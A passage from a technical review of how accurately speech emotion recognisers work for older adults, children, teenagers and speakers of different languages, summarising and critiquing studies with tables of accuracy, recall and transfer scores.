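| Statistical parity | 1.92 | 3.12 | 1.95 |

The age figures are averages of the absolute differences between pairs of age groups, so they do not show whether Qwen2-Audio was less accurate for the oldest actors, the youngest or those in between. The paper also does not give the groups' age limits.

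The 15.62-point accuracy gap also seems too large to fit the recall figures. Every CREMA-D actor performed the same sentences in the same six emotions, so the mix of emotions should be almost the same in each age group. If so, a group's accuracy is close to the plain average of its six recalls, and two groups' accuracies cannot differ by much more than their recalls do on average. An average recall gap of 5.01 points should therefore mean an accuracy gap of at most about 5 points. The published gap is three times as large, and the figures for gender and ethnicity exceed the limit too.

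The reported accuracy gaps may be sums of the differences in recall across emotions, when they should be averages. This would fit the results for another corpus, EmoV-DB, which has five emotions and an accuracy gap between men and women (36.96) almost exactly five times the recall gap (7.39). If the same thing happened with CREMA-D, the real accuracy gaps would be about 2.6 points for age, 1.7 for gender and 1.4 for ethnicity. Age would still have the largest gap, but it would be small. Until someone recalculates the figures from the model's answers, the recall gap of 5 points is safer to quote.

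Temperature affected accuracy gaps more than it affected the other two measures. The balance between performance and fairness was best at temperatures of 0.7 or below.

#### More errors for younger actors

For two other recognisers the direction of the age difference is known. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, fine-tuned HuBERT and WavLM, two pretrained speech models similar to wav2vec 2.0, on CREMA-D. They compared actors aged 20 to 35 with all the others. Instead of counting wrong labels, they measured how far the recogniser's probabilities were from the truth. If p is the probability that the recogniser gave to an emotion, then for each clip:

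error = −log(p) if the clip has that emotion
error = −log(1 − p) if it does not

For an angry clip, a recogniser that gives anger a probability of 0.9 has a smaller error than one that gives it 0.4, but simple accuracy counts both answers as correct if no other emotion has a higher probability.

The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to predict these errors. Its inputs were the speaker's age group, sex, race and ethnicity, and 100 numbers taken from the recogniser's representation of the voice. They used the weight the network learned for age group as their measure of age bias. A positive weight means larger errors for actors aged 20 to 35, and a weight of zero means age group made no difference.

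For both recognisers, the weights were positive for five of the six emotions. They were largest for neutral speech, at 0.071 with HuBERT and 0.059 with WavLM, and close to zero for happiness with WavLM (0.001). For fear, the weights were negative (−0.037 and −0.046), meaning that errors were larger for the actors over 35. Ogunnubi and colleagues call the age bias moderate. Sex mattered more than age for some emotions, with a weight of up to 0.180 for happiness, where errors were larger for men.

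This is evidence against a general disadvantage for actors over 35, but it is weak evidence about people over 60, who are only a small part of that group. The researchers split the data by clip rather than by actor, so the recognisers had probably been trained on most of the test voices. That could hide a difficulty with unfamiliar older voices. Including 100 features of the voice may also hide some of the age effect, because ageing changes the voice. If a recogniser makes more errors on hoarse voices, and older actors are more often hoarse, the small network can link those errors to hoarseness and leave the weight for age near zero.

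### Older people telling their own stories

Acted sentences are a poor guide to how well a recogniser would work in a care home or on a telephone line. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (Schuller, Batliner and colleagues, 2020) describes a task using older people's natural speech, set for that year's ComParE competition at Interspeech. The German corpus contains 87 speakers aged 60 or over, 55 of them women, who each told three stories about positive and negative experiences. Teams classified each story's arousal and valence as low, medium or high. Random guessing would give an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 33.3%.

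According to *Embedded Emotions* (Schiller, Mertes and André, 2020), the organisers produced the labels by averaging the speaker's own rating of their emotional state with ratings that experts made afterwards, then dividing the result into the three levels. The labels therefore combine felt and perceived emotion. Each of the three parts of the corpus (for training, development and the final test) has 29 speakers, and no speaker is in more than one part.

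The organisers' best baseline systems reached a UAR of 50.4% for arousal and 49.0% for valence on the test set. Soğancıoğlu, Verkholyak and colleagues (2020), in *Is Everything Fine, Grandma?*, raised this to 57.5% and 63.7%. They used the sound of the voice for arousal and the words for valence, and their results show how much this choice matters:

| Test UAR | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 50.4% | 49.0% |
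| Soğancıoğlu and colleagues: sound only | 48.8% | 44.3% |
| Soğancıoğlu and colleagues: words only | 41.2% | 63.7% |
| Soğancıoğlu and colleagues: own sound system combined with baseline | 57.5% | – |

The best arousal result came from combining two systems with a rule. If one system predicted "low" and the other "high", the combined prediction was "medium". In most other disagreements, the rule favoured whichever label was rarer in the data.

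For valence, the team machine-translated the German transcripts, because better tools exist for English. They looked up the words of each story in German and English dictionaries that list how positive or negative words are, and also used other sentiment tools designed for written English. Just five dictionary features gave a UAR of 61.9% in cross-validation, where each part of the labelled data is used in turn as the test set. Schiller and colleagues looked through a sample of the stories and found that those with high or low valence often contained obvious clues such as "happy", "sad" or even "positive story", which is one reason words worked so well. A good valence score in this challenge therefore mostly reflects text analysis, and would not carry over to an older person who says "I'm fine" in a miserable voice.

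Arousal scores differed widely between the development and test sets. Schiller and colleagues trained a network on audiobook recordings to tell men from women, then used its internal features to recognise arousal. Their system scored 55.0% on the development set but only 39.5% on the test set. The organisers' system scored 35.0% on a development run and 50.4% on the test set. With 29 speakers in each set, the ranking of two systems can depend on which speakers are in the test set, so the 7-point lead over the baseline for arousal might not hold with other speakers.

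The challenge had no younger comparison group, so we can't use its results to measure an age gap. Nobody knows whether the system that scored a UAR of 57.5% for arousal would have scored higher on 30-year-olds telling the same kind of story.

#### From acted clips to conversation

In *Are we all good actors?*, Grossi, Milella and colleagues (2024) tested how well a recogniser trained on acted speech identifies emotions in older Italians' speech. They trained it on Emozionalmente, a corpus in which 431 volunteers recorded themselves performing sentences in seven emotional states, including neutral. Only 18 of its 6,902 clips are by people over 60. The researchers kept the 2,253 clips whose intended emotion at least 60% of listeners had recognised, and trained a set of decision trees on 30 handcrafted features. On clips from the same corpus by speakers not used in training, the recogniser had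 a macro-F1 of 39%.

Macro-F1 fell to 18% on 120 film and television clips from SER_AMPEL, spoken by 10 older voice actors. The recogniser identified none of the 34 angry clips and labelled almost half of them "fear". Macro-F1 was 26% on 57 recordings of natural conversation about songs that brought back memories. The two scores are not comparable because the second is an average over only three emotions, the only ones listeners had found in those recordings.

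The recogniser's main problem in the conversations was joy. It identified 6% of the joyful recordings and labelled 64% of them "neutral". Grossi and colleagues suggest that ageing may partly explain this, because older voices tend to be quieter, shakier and more often interrupted by pauses. But 12 of the 40 people in the conversations were aged 20 to 55, and the researchers do not give separate scores for them. Someone who smiles at an old song also probably sounds less joyful than a volunteer told to perform joy, whatever their age. The recordings lasted about 15 seconds on average, and the researchers heard the emotion often change within a recording. Either the weaker expression of joy or the changing emotion could explain the low score without an age effect.

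### The same tasks for students and older adults

The most closely matched comparison of older and younger speakers is in French. For *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 young adults, with an average age of 21, to extend an existing corpus of older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment. Both groups did computer exercises that train memory, attention and other abilities, helped by an animated on-screen assistant that an experimenter secretly controlled. To provoke stronger emotions, the experimenters told some participants that exercises were easier or harder than they were, or had the assistant criticise or congratulate them.

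Six trained students rated 1,496 clips of the young adults, each about eight seconds long. They rated the intensity of 23 emotional states. The researchers later chose the five most relevant in both age groups: relaxed, interested, frustrated, annoyed and surprised. The students also rated five "appraisal dimensions", which are arousal and four aspects of how a person seems to judge the situation: how unexpected it is, how pleasant it is, how well it serves their goals and how well they can cope with it.

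The models combined the voice, an automatic transcript and the video image. A pretrained network processed each one, and a final step merged their predictions. The researchers trained and tested the models on the same age group, on one age group and then the other, and on both groups together. They used CCC throughout, and when the training and test data came from the same corpus, no participant's clips were in both.

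Using voice, words and face together, the models predicted both emotions and appraisals more accurately for older adults than for young adults, whichever group they were trained on. The evidence for this difference was very strong, with a Bayes factor above 1,000 (the data were more than 1,000 times as probable under this hypothesis as under its rival). For the young adults, models trained on their own group had an average CCC of 0.252 for the five emotional states and 0.374 for overall ratings of the five appraisal dimensions. The voice alone gave only about 0.18 in both cases, and the transcript was more useful. Because the age comparison combined all three sources, it does not show whether older adults' emotions were easier to recognise from their voices alone.

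Fournier and colleagues offer two explanations for the older group's advantage. The young adults may have expressed their emotions in more varied ways, which made them harder to model, or the older adults may have been more engaged and so shown a richer range of emotions. Questionnaires support the second explanation, as the older participants reported more interest, less fatigue and less desire to give up, and liked the assistant more. Students recruited on campus who found the exercises dull may have expressed less emotion. A richer range would also raise the CCC even if the models' errors stayed the same size. On either explanation, the older group's advantage may come from this setting, and a task that bored older people and excited students could reverse it.

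Scores fell when models were trained on one age group and tested on the other, whichever group they were trained on. The researchers treated scores of up to 0.1 as practically no better than chance. By that standard, models trained on older adults could no longer recognise young adults' emotional states. The evidence was inconclusive for models trained on young adults and tested on older ones, although the researchers describe both results as a drop to chance. Predictions of the appraisal dimensions stayed above chance in both directions.

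The researchers conclude from this that appraisals generalise better across ages than emotion labels, but their analysis supports a weaker claim. It found strong evidence that the loss from switching age groups did not depend on whether the models predicted emotions or appraisals. Appraisals remained above chance because their scores were higher to begin with, which is still a practical reason to use them in a system for people of all ages.

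Training the French models on both age groups neither helped nor harmed, compared with training on the tested group alone. But in BiMotion, adding younger speakers to the training data raised the score for older English speakers by 12 points. The amount of added data may explain much of the difference, because the English training set gained 28,200 clips, while the French models for older adults could gain at most 1,496.

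## How accurately are the emotions of children and teenagers recognised?

Recognisers have scored lower on children's speech than on adults' in the few tests that allow a comparison. In each test, though, the children's and adults' recordings also differ in other ways, such as the language, the emotion labels or the number of speakers. Teenagers' speech has been studied even less. A small Danish study found no significant difference between teenagers and adults aged 55 or over, but it could reliably have detected only a very large one.

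### Children talking to a robot dog

The best-known corpus of children's emotional speech is FAU Aibo. *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009) describes how 51 German children aged 10 to 13 talked to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The children believed the robot was responding to their commands, but a human operator was making it perform a fixed series of actions. It sometimes disobeyed, which provoked emotional reactions. The corpus has 9.2 hours of speech, cut into 18,216 short clips.

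Five linguistics students labelled every word. A majority chose "neutral" for 81% of the 48,401 words, "joyful" for 101 words and "angry" for 84. Because some emotions had so few examples, the researchers merged the labels into five classes: anger (which includes irritation and telling the robot off), emphatic, neutral, positive and "rest". The positive class is mostly "motherese", the tone people use with babies and pets. All these labels are based on what adults heard, and Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga point out that children may understand emotions differently from adults and that their expressions may not match their feelings.

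In 2009, Schuller and colleagues used the corpus for the first SER challenge. Teams trained their recognisers on speech from 26 children at one school and tested them on speech from 25 at another. The organisers' best systems reached a UAR of 38.2% with five emotion classes (chance is 20%) and 67.7% when classifying emotions only as negative or not (chance is 50%). The five-class system's accuracy was 39.2%, well below the 65.1% achievable by always choosing "neutral".

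The organisers made the task hard on purpose by including every clip, even those on which the labellers disagreed. In their earlier experiments on part of the corpus, UAR with four classes was above 65% when they kept only the cases with a majority label, and close to 80% when they kept only the clearest examples. The choice of clips can therefore change a score by more than most of the age gaps in this field.

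Recognisers have improved little on this corpus since then. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and colleagues (2024), in *INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge Revisited*, trained 43 models from the intervening 15 years on the original data, then tuned the best five. The top scores were 45.4% with five classes and 71.7% with two. The winners in 2009 reached 41.7% and 70.3%, and a combination of the best entries reached 44.0% and 71.2%. These small gains overstate the improvement, because the researchers deliberately picked the best settings using the test set. Newer models did not consistently beat older ones.

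#### How do the scores compare with those for adults?

Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, repeated the experiment on MSP-Podcast. One version of wav2vec 2.0 scored 65.0% on four emotions in the podcasts and 44.8% on the five classes in FAU Aibo. A fairer comparison is how far each score lies between guessing and perfection:

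adjusted score = (UAR − chance) ÷ (100% − chance)

This gives 53% for the podcasts and 31% for the children. Age is only one possible reason for the difference. The model had already been trained on MSP-Podcast to rate arousal, valence and dominance, and its pretraining had included no German. The podcast test also left out clips on which the labellers disagreed, whereas the children's test kept them.

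Recognition scores varied less between children than between podcast speakers. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured this variation with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same score. Averaged over the models that beat chance, it was 0.14 for the five-class children's task and 0.33 for the podcasts. Some of that difference may be noise, because each child in the test set has about 330 clips and podcast speakers typically have far fewer.

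Speech language models do much worse on FAU Aibo. Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026), in *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?*, tested three of them zero-shot. Qwen2-Audio had a UAR of 20.6%, Qwen2.5-Omni 23.0% and Audio Flamingo 3 25.3%, all close to chance. In a four-emotion test on IEMOCAP, which records English-speaking adult actors, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 54.1% and Audio Flamingo 3 75.4%.

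Models trained on other children from the corpus score about 45%, so the children's voices can't be the whole explanation. The labels are a more likely problem. Without training examples, a model has to guess what "emphatic" sounds like, and "rest" is whatever was left over after the researchers had formed the other classes.

Another result from the same experiment suggests that the pitch of children's voices is not the main difficulty. Tsangko and colleagues added a description of each clip to the prompt, covering its pitch, energy and four other properties. They defined "high" and "low" relative to the rest of the corpus, so a "high" pitch meant high for one of these children. If the models had mainly been mistaking ordinary children's voices for excited adult ones, the descriptions should have helped a lot. They raised UAR by only 1 to 3 points, compared with 2 to 4 points for the adults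 in IEMOCAP, but the models may have made poor use of them.

### Child and adult voices in Mexican Spanish

The Mexican Emotional Speech Database avoids some of these problems because its children and adults speak the same language and act the same six emotions. The dataset's description, *Mexican Emotional Speech Database (MESD)* (Duville, Alonso-Valerdi and Ibarra-Zarate, 2022), lists the speakers as three women and two men in their early to mid-twenties and six children with an average age of 9.8. None was a professional actor. The dataset has 288 single-word clips each for men, women and children.

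Duville, Alonso-Valerdi and Ibarra-Zarate (2021), in *Mexican Emotional Speech Database Based on Semantic, Frequency, Familiarity, Concreteness, and Cultural*, trained a separate classifier for each type of voice, using handcrafted features. Accuracy was 93.3% for men, 89.4% for women and 83.3% for children. The gap of 6 to 10 points between children and adults can't safely be attributed to age because of how the researchers built the database.

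Duville and colleagues recorded four times as many words as they needed, then kept the recordings whose emotions a classifier could best tell apart. They used the same type of classifier to produce the scores, so the scores come from clips that suited it. They say they wanted to give future listeners clear examples of each emotion, not to measure how well a recogniser works on unselected speech.

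The number of voices also differs, with the same 288 words coming from two men, three women or six children, so the children's classifier had to handle more variety. The researchers' list of the best actors suggests that they took each emotion from one adult or one pair of children. For example, all the women's happy words seem to come from one woman who supplied no other emotion. A classifier could label those words correctly just by recognising her voice, and this shortcut may have raised the three scores by different amounts.

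The gap between women and children may be only four words. This assumes that Duville and colleagues divided the final database as they did when they tested individual adults and pairs of children, with 222 words for training and 66 for testing.

### Do recognisers trained on adults work for children?

A developer who wants to put an emotion recogniser in a toy or a reading app for children will probably start with one trained on adults. The results above don't show how well such a recogniser works on children, because the classifiers in the Mexican study and the best models for FAU Aibo were trained on children's voices. Few researchers have published direct tests of adult-trained recognisers on children's speech.

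*Advancing Emotionally Aware Child–Robot Interaction with Biophysical Data and Insight-Driven Affective Computing* describes a recogniser trained on ESD, whose speakers are adults, and EmoUERJ, a corpus of Brazilian Portuguese. The recogniser's average accuracy was 83% during live conversations between children and NAO, a small humanoid robot. Accuracy depends on the mix of emotions, though, and children talking to a friendly robot may spend most of the time in one or two of them. The figure also covers only children, so it does not show whether the recogniser would have been more accurate for adults in the same conversations.

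Emotion recognisers trained on adult speech will probably lose some accuracy on children's speech. *A Wav2vec2-Based Experimental Study on Self-Supervised Learning Methods to Improve Child Speech* (2022) explains that children have higher voices and shorter vocal tracts than adults. Labelled recordings of children are also scarce. In adults, a raised pitch often accompanies anger, happiness or fear, and Duville and colleagues add that happy speech involves a shorter vocal tract than sad or angry speech. A child's ordinary voice has both features, so a recogniser trained only on adults might classify a calm child's speech as happy or excited. Its errors would then occur mainly on calm and sad speech, and average accuracy could hide this pattern.

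Speech recognition systems, which identify words or sounds, can be much less accurate on children's speech when they are trained on adults. In *End-to-end acoustic modelling for phone recognition of young readers* (2021), the share of speech sounds that six adult-trained systems got wrong was on average 51 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The least affected system made about twice as many errors on children's speech, and the most affected about ten times as many. An emotion recogniser may lose less accuracy because it doesn't have to identify every sound, but one that relies partly on the words would probably be affected by some of these errors.

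A clean test of the effect of age would need children and adults doing the same task in the same language, with the same labels. Existing corpora make this difficult. *Self Supervised Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Cross-Corpus and Cross-Language Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) includes FAU Aibo among its corpora, but reduces the children's labels to positive or negative valence. When researchers train on acted adult speech and test on FAU Aibo, they change both the speakers' age and the type of speech, and often the language too.

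### Teenagers and older adults in Denmark

The Danish study, *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, gave teenagers and older adults the same task. Twelve teenagers aged 15 to 19 and 12 adults aged 55 to 82, all native speakers of Danish, said "It is time to get ready" in English and in Danish, trying to sound happy, sad, angry or calm. Each person made two attempts at each emotion in each language, for a total of 384 recordings. The researchers had also tried sentences with emotional content in a pilot, but dropped them because some participants struggled with English words such as "unfortunately".

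The task resembled a game. A screen showed each emotion as a target on a chart of valence and arousal, and participants tried to hit it with their voice. A wav2vec 2.0 recogniser trained on MSP-Podcast then placed the recording on the same chart. The error was the straight-line distance between the two points:

error = √[(V − V*)² + (A − A*)²]

V and A are the valence and arousal the recogniser assigns to a recording, and V* and A* are the target values. In the pilot, the target for "happy" was a valence of 0.4 and an arousal of 0.3. If the recogniser placed a "happy" recording at the centre of the chart, where both are 0, the error was 0.5.

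The table gives the mean errors. The gap is the older adults' error minus the teenagers', divided by the within-group standard deviation, so a positive gap means the teenagers came closer to the target.

| Language and emotion | Teenagers | Adults 55+ | Gap in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, angry | 0.504 | 0.590 | 0.45 | 0.291 |
| English, calm | 0.409 | 0.465 | 0.39 | 0.346 |
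| English, happy | 0.472 | 0.527 | 0.27 | 0.522 |
| English, sad | 0.396 | 0.372 | −0.17 | 0.670 |
| Danish, angry | 0.472 | 0.435 | −0.22 | 0.598 |
| Danish, calm | 0.492 | 0.470 | −0.19 | 0.656 |
| Danish, happy | 0.568 | 0.590 | 0.11 | 0.796 |
| Danish, sad | 0.285 | 0.372 | 0.61 | 0.150 |

The recogniser's error was smaller for the teenagers in five of the eight comparisons, but no difference was statistically significant. The researchers take this as a sign that the recogniser is fairly robust to age.

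#### What can the null result show?

With 12 people in each group, a t-test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. That is roughly twice the largest gap in the table. If the true gap for angry speech in English were the observed 0.45, a study of this size would detect it about 18% of the time. For the gap of 0.61 in sad Danish speech, the figure is about 30%. A rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance, where d is the gap in standard deviations:

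people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

For angry speech in English, this comes to about 80 teenagers and 80 older adults. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error between them, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from 0.08 lower for the older adults to 0.25 higher. At the upper end, the older adults' error would be 50% larger than the teenagers', so the study can't rule out a gap that would matter in practice.

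The recogniser also performed too poorly for this to be a sensitive test of differences between groups. If the main study used the same targets as the pilot, a system that always answered with the centre of the chart would have had an average error of 0.53. The recogniser's average error over the four emotions was between 0.45 and 0.49, depending on the age group and language. A recogniser that detects so little emotion in anyone's voice can't do much better with one group than the other.

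Some errors were unrelated to how well people expressed an emotion. The recogniser treated silence as sad, so a participant who hesitated could score well on sadness by accident. Several people laughed while trying to sound angry, and the recogniser placed them near "happy". Teenagers were more likely to call the task awkward, while some older adults found it fun. The participant with acting experience beat the others on all four emotions, which suggests the game partly measured acting skill.

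Even a much larger version of this study would leave out people aged 20 to 50, the group on which recognisers probably work best. Without them, equal errors for teenagers and older adults could mean that the recogniser works equally well at all ages, or that it works equally badly for both groups. The results also provide little evidence about younger children, whose voices differ more from adults' than those of 15- to 19-year-olds do.

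The researchers also report no significant difference between Danish and English, but all their published tests compare the two age groups within one language. Since the same people spoke both languages, the natural test would compare each person's error in Danish with their error in English. The average error was about 0.46 in Danish and 0.47 in English. However, participants always made their two English attempts at an emotion before the two Danish ones, and the screen showed them where each attempt had landed. Practice may have reduced their Danish error enough to hide a disadvantage for Danish.

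## How much accuracy is lost when a recogniser meets a new language?

Recognisers trained in one language and tested in another usually score 10 to 45 percentage points lower than recognisers trained in the test language, though most still beat chance. Nearly all of these tests also change the corpus, so the change of language probably accounts for only part of the loss.

### Three ways to compare languages

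Suppose a developer has one labelled corpus in English and another in German. The simplest evaluation is to train and test a separate recogniser on each. This shows how well a recogniser can do in German when it has German training data, but not whether German is harder than English, because one corpus may be harder for reasons unrelated to language.

In zero-shot transfer, the developer trains on English and tests on German. Unlike a speech language model used zero-shot, the recogniser learns from labelled clips, but none of them are in German. Its pretrained network may have heard unlabelled German. Anyone who deploys a recogniser in a language without an emotion corpus is in this situation. The loss compares two recognisers on the same test clips:

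transfer loss = score after training on the test language − score after training on other languages

Chance levels differ between studies, so it also helps to work out how much of the above-chance performance survives:

share kept = (transfer score − chance) ÷ (within-language score − chance)

If a German-trained recogniser scores 90% on German speech, an English-trained one scores 55% on it, and chance is 20%, the loss is 35 percentage points and the share of above-chance accuracy kept is 50%.

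In joint multilingual training, the developer trains one recogniser on the English and German clips together and tests it on each language. This shows whether one recogniser can serve both groups and whether extra data in one language helps with the other, but not how well the recogniser would work on a third language.

Latif, Qayyum and colleagues (2018), in *Cross Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, tried all three designs on Urdu, with English, German and Italian as the other languages. Their recogniser only had to tell positive from negative emotions. Training on a single Western language gave much worse results on Urdu than training on Urdu itself, and training on all three narrowed the difference. The recogniser did better than the Urdu-only one once more than about 30% of the Urdu test data was added to its training. But the Urdu clips came from television talk shows and the others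 from actors in studios, so the recogniser met a new type of speech as well as a new language.

### Separate recognisers for each language

*EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest set of within-language scores, covering ten pretrained speech models on 32 corpora in 14 languages. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained a small network on its output. Whisper large v3, which was trained to transcribe speech in many languages, scored highest on 23 corpora. WavLM large, pretrained only on English, was usually close behind. The table gives their UAR on some of the corpora.

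| Language (corpus) | Emotions | Chance | WavLM large | Whisper large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic (ASED) | 5 | 20.0% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| German (EmoDB) | 7 | 14.3% | 92.6% | 91.3% |
| Urdu | 4 | 25.0% | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| Persian (ShEMO) | 6 | 16.7% | 71.7% | 80.2% |
| Greek (AESDD) | 5 | 20.0% | 84.4% | 79.1% |
| Italian (Emozionalmente) | 7 | 14.3% | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| Italian (EMOVO) | 7 | 14.3% | 48.8% | 57.8% |
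| Bengali (SUBESCO) | 7 | 14.3% | 65.3% | 73.1% |
| Russian (RESD) | 7 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Mandarin (MER2023) | 6 | 16.7% | 48.2% | 61.2% |
| Mandarin (M3ED) | 7 | 14.3% | 26.6% | 32.8% |
| English (TESS) | 7 | 14.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| English (MSP-Podcast) | 8 | 12.5% | 18.6% | 22.2% |

These scores do not rank languages by difficulty. English has both the highest and the lowest score for Whisper, almost 78 points apart. Scores on the two Italian corpora differ by 19 points, even though both corpora have the same number of emotions. Italian looks far harder than German if only EMOVO and EmoDB are compared, but replacing EMOVO with Emozionalmente would more than halve that gap.

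The Amharic result is more informative because WavLM was pretrained only on English. It still reached 96.4% on acted Amharic, so a recogniser can do very well in a language missing from its pretraining if it is trained on labelled clips in that language.

In *Using Large Speech Models for Feature Extraction in Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024), D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues compared the small multilingual version of Whisper with its counterpart pretrained only on English. They trained separate classifiers for nine non-English corpora. Average macro-F1 was 60.9% with the multilingual model and 58.2% with the English one. But among the wav2vec 2.0 models, the large English-only model scored 57.5%, well above the 40.9% for XLS-R, pretrained on 128 languages.

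### Training on one language and testing on another

Recognisers score much lower when they get no labelled clips from the test corpus. In *SER Evals*, Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem (2024) trained classifiers on 19 corpora, using nine pretrained models. The best models averaged about 78% macro-F1 on held-back clips from the training corpus. For the transfer test, the researchers trained on one of nine corpora with matching emotion lists and tested on the other eight. The best models averaged 19% to 20%. Random guessing among seven equally common emotions would give about 14%, so the models kept very little of their advantage over chance.

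That average is not purely cross-language, because eight of the 72 pairs of training and test corpora share a language (English or Italian). Osman and colleagues also adjusted the recognisers' answers to fit the mix of emotions in each test corpus, which a developer facing a new language would not know. This should have raised the transfer scores. The training corpus made a big difference, and BAUM, a Turkish corpus, gave much better transfer than MELD, the English corpus based on *Friends*. Osman and colleagues report that recognisers generalised best to the Urdu and Greek corpora, but their own list excludes both from the transfer test.

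#### A better result with a different pretrained model

Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, suspected that earlier benchmarks had left out the most suitable kind of pretrained model, so they added TRILLsson, a model designed to capture how speech sounds, such as its pitch and rhythm, more than the words it contains. The test covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The table shows TRILLsson's accuracy with the better of two classifiers. The English corpus is CREMA-D.

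| Training language | Tested on English | Tested on German | Tested on Greek | Tested on Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as test | 79.7% | 98.7% | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| English | – | 79.3% | 67.9% | 51.7% |
| German | 54.8% | – | 73.9% | 55.6% |
| Greek | 53.2% | 91.1% | – | 53.3% |
| Spanish | 49.7% | 58.0% | 63.0% | – |

Average accuracy fell from 90% within a language to 63% across languages, so the recognisers kept about 61% of their above-chance performance. The other pretrained models lost far more. When trained on CREMA-D and tested on Greek, the next best model scored 55.4% and the worst 32.2%. The loss therefore depends partly on the recogniser, and a figure from one model is weak evidence of how far apart two languages are.

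In the table, training on the Spanish corpus gave the lowest score on each of the other corpora, and Spanish test clips had the largest average loss, at 35 points. This is the Mexican corpus described above, in which every clip is a single word and a third of the clips are by children. In Osman and colleagues' version, its clips last 0.7 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for the German corpus and 4.1 for the Greek one. A recogniser trained on whole sentences may struggle with such short clips in any language.

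#### Adding more languages to the training data

In *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, Mi, Ma and Toda (2026) asked how much of the loss a developer can recover without clips in the test language. They used four emotions (happy, angry, sad and neutral), so chance is 25%. They started each recogniser from a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on the source language, then fine-tuned it on that language alone or on that language plus three others, always leaving out the test language.

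They also developed a training method with two additions. The first pulls the recogniser's internal representations of clips with the same emotion closer together, and gives pairs from different languages 2.5 times the weight of pairs from the same language. The second penalises the recogniser if another network can identify the speaker from those representations. The method aims to keep the features that, for example, angry speech has in common and discard those specific to one language or voice. The table gives UAR.

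| Source → test language | Source only | Source + three others | Same data, new method | Trained on test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → German | 52.2% | 88.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Mandarin → German | 85.4% | 88.5% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| French → German | 73.9% | 81.0% | 88.9% | 95.4% |
| English → French | 45.8% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Mandarin → French | 72.9% | 79.2% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
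| German → French | 47.9% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| English → Mandarin | 58.4% | 71.1% | 78.1% | 97.1% |
| German → Mandarin | 48.8% | 53.6% | 73.9% | 91.8% |
| French → Mandarin | 50.1% | 57.6% | 72.9% | 90.2% |
| Average | 59.5% | 73.2% | 82.3% | 91.9% |

On average, a recogniser trained on one other language keeps about half of the above-chance performance. Adding three more training languages raises this to 72%, and the new method raises it to 86%. The average loss falls from 32 points with one training language to under 10 with the new method.

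It is less clear that the variety of languages helped. For the English-to-German test, the added data included the Mandarin clips, and training on Mandarin alone gave 85.4%, so most of the jump from 52% to 88% could come from that one well-matched corpus. The German and French test sets also have only 38 and 42 clips, so a single mistake moves UAR by roughly 2.5 points. The Mandarin results are more reliable because they rest on 1,400 clips, and the remaining loss there is larger, at 17 to 19 points.

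### Do related languages transfer better?

If speakers of languages in the same family express emotion through their voices in similar ways, a recogniser trained on Spanish should do better on Italian than one trained on Mandarin. Two studies from 2026 set out to test this.

Dal Rì, Garau and Conci (2026), in *Tackling Cross-Lingual Generalization in Speech Emotion Recognition via Linguistic Grouping*, used five Romance languages and five others: Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, Mandarin, English and Russian. They fine-tuned a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 to recognise six emotions. For each Romance language, they trained one recogniser on the other four Romance languages and five more, each on a different set of four non-Romance languages. The last column of the table gives the results of joint training on all ten languages. Scores are UAR, and chance is 16.7%.

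| Test language | Trained on itself | Four other Romance | Four non-Romance: average | Four non-Romance: best | All ten jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.4% | 58.4% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 77.4% |
| Italian | 81.0% | 62.3% | 57.0% | 62.3% | 73.8% |
| Portuguese | 75.1% | 62.8% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 96.4% |
| Romanian | 98.3% | 68.2% | 53.4% | 58.0% | 96.3% |
| Spanish | 62.9% | 43.0% | 40.6% | 41.6% | 80.3% |

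Training on related languages gave the best transfer score for all five Romance languages, though Italian was a tie. The advantage over the average non-Romance training set was 7 points overall, but only about 2 for French and Spanish. Compared with the best non-Romance set, the advantage almost disappeared for three of the five languages. It was largest for Romanian, whose corpus has only three of the six emotions. The Italian comparison was somewhat unfair to the related languages, because without the large Italian corpus the Romance training set had only about 5,000 clips, fewer than any non-Romance set. Bengali, English and Russian are also distant relatives of the Romance languages, which may have made the contrast smaller.

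Monisha and Sultana (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Cross-lingual Acoustic-Phonetic Similarities on Multilingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, found a clearer pattern. They compared three Indo-Aryan languages (Bangla, Hindi and Odia) with two Germanic ones (English and German), using 38 handcrafted features and four emotions: anger, happiness, fear and sadness. Chance accuracy is about 25%. The table shows the accuracy of the best of five classifiers for each language pair.

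| Training language | Tested on Bangla | Tested on Hindi | Tested on Odia | Tested on English | Tested on German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as test | 81% | 83% | 91% | 72% | 89% |
| Bangla | – | 63% | 55% | 48% | 46% |
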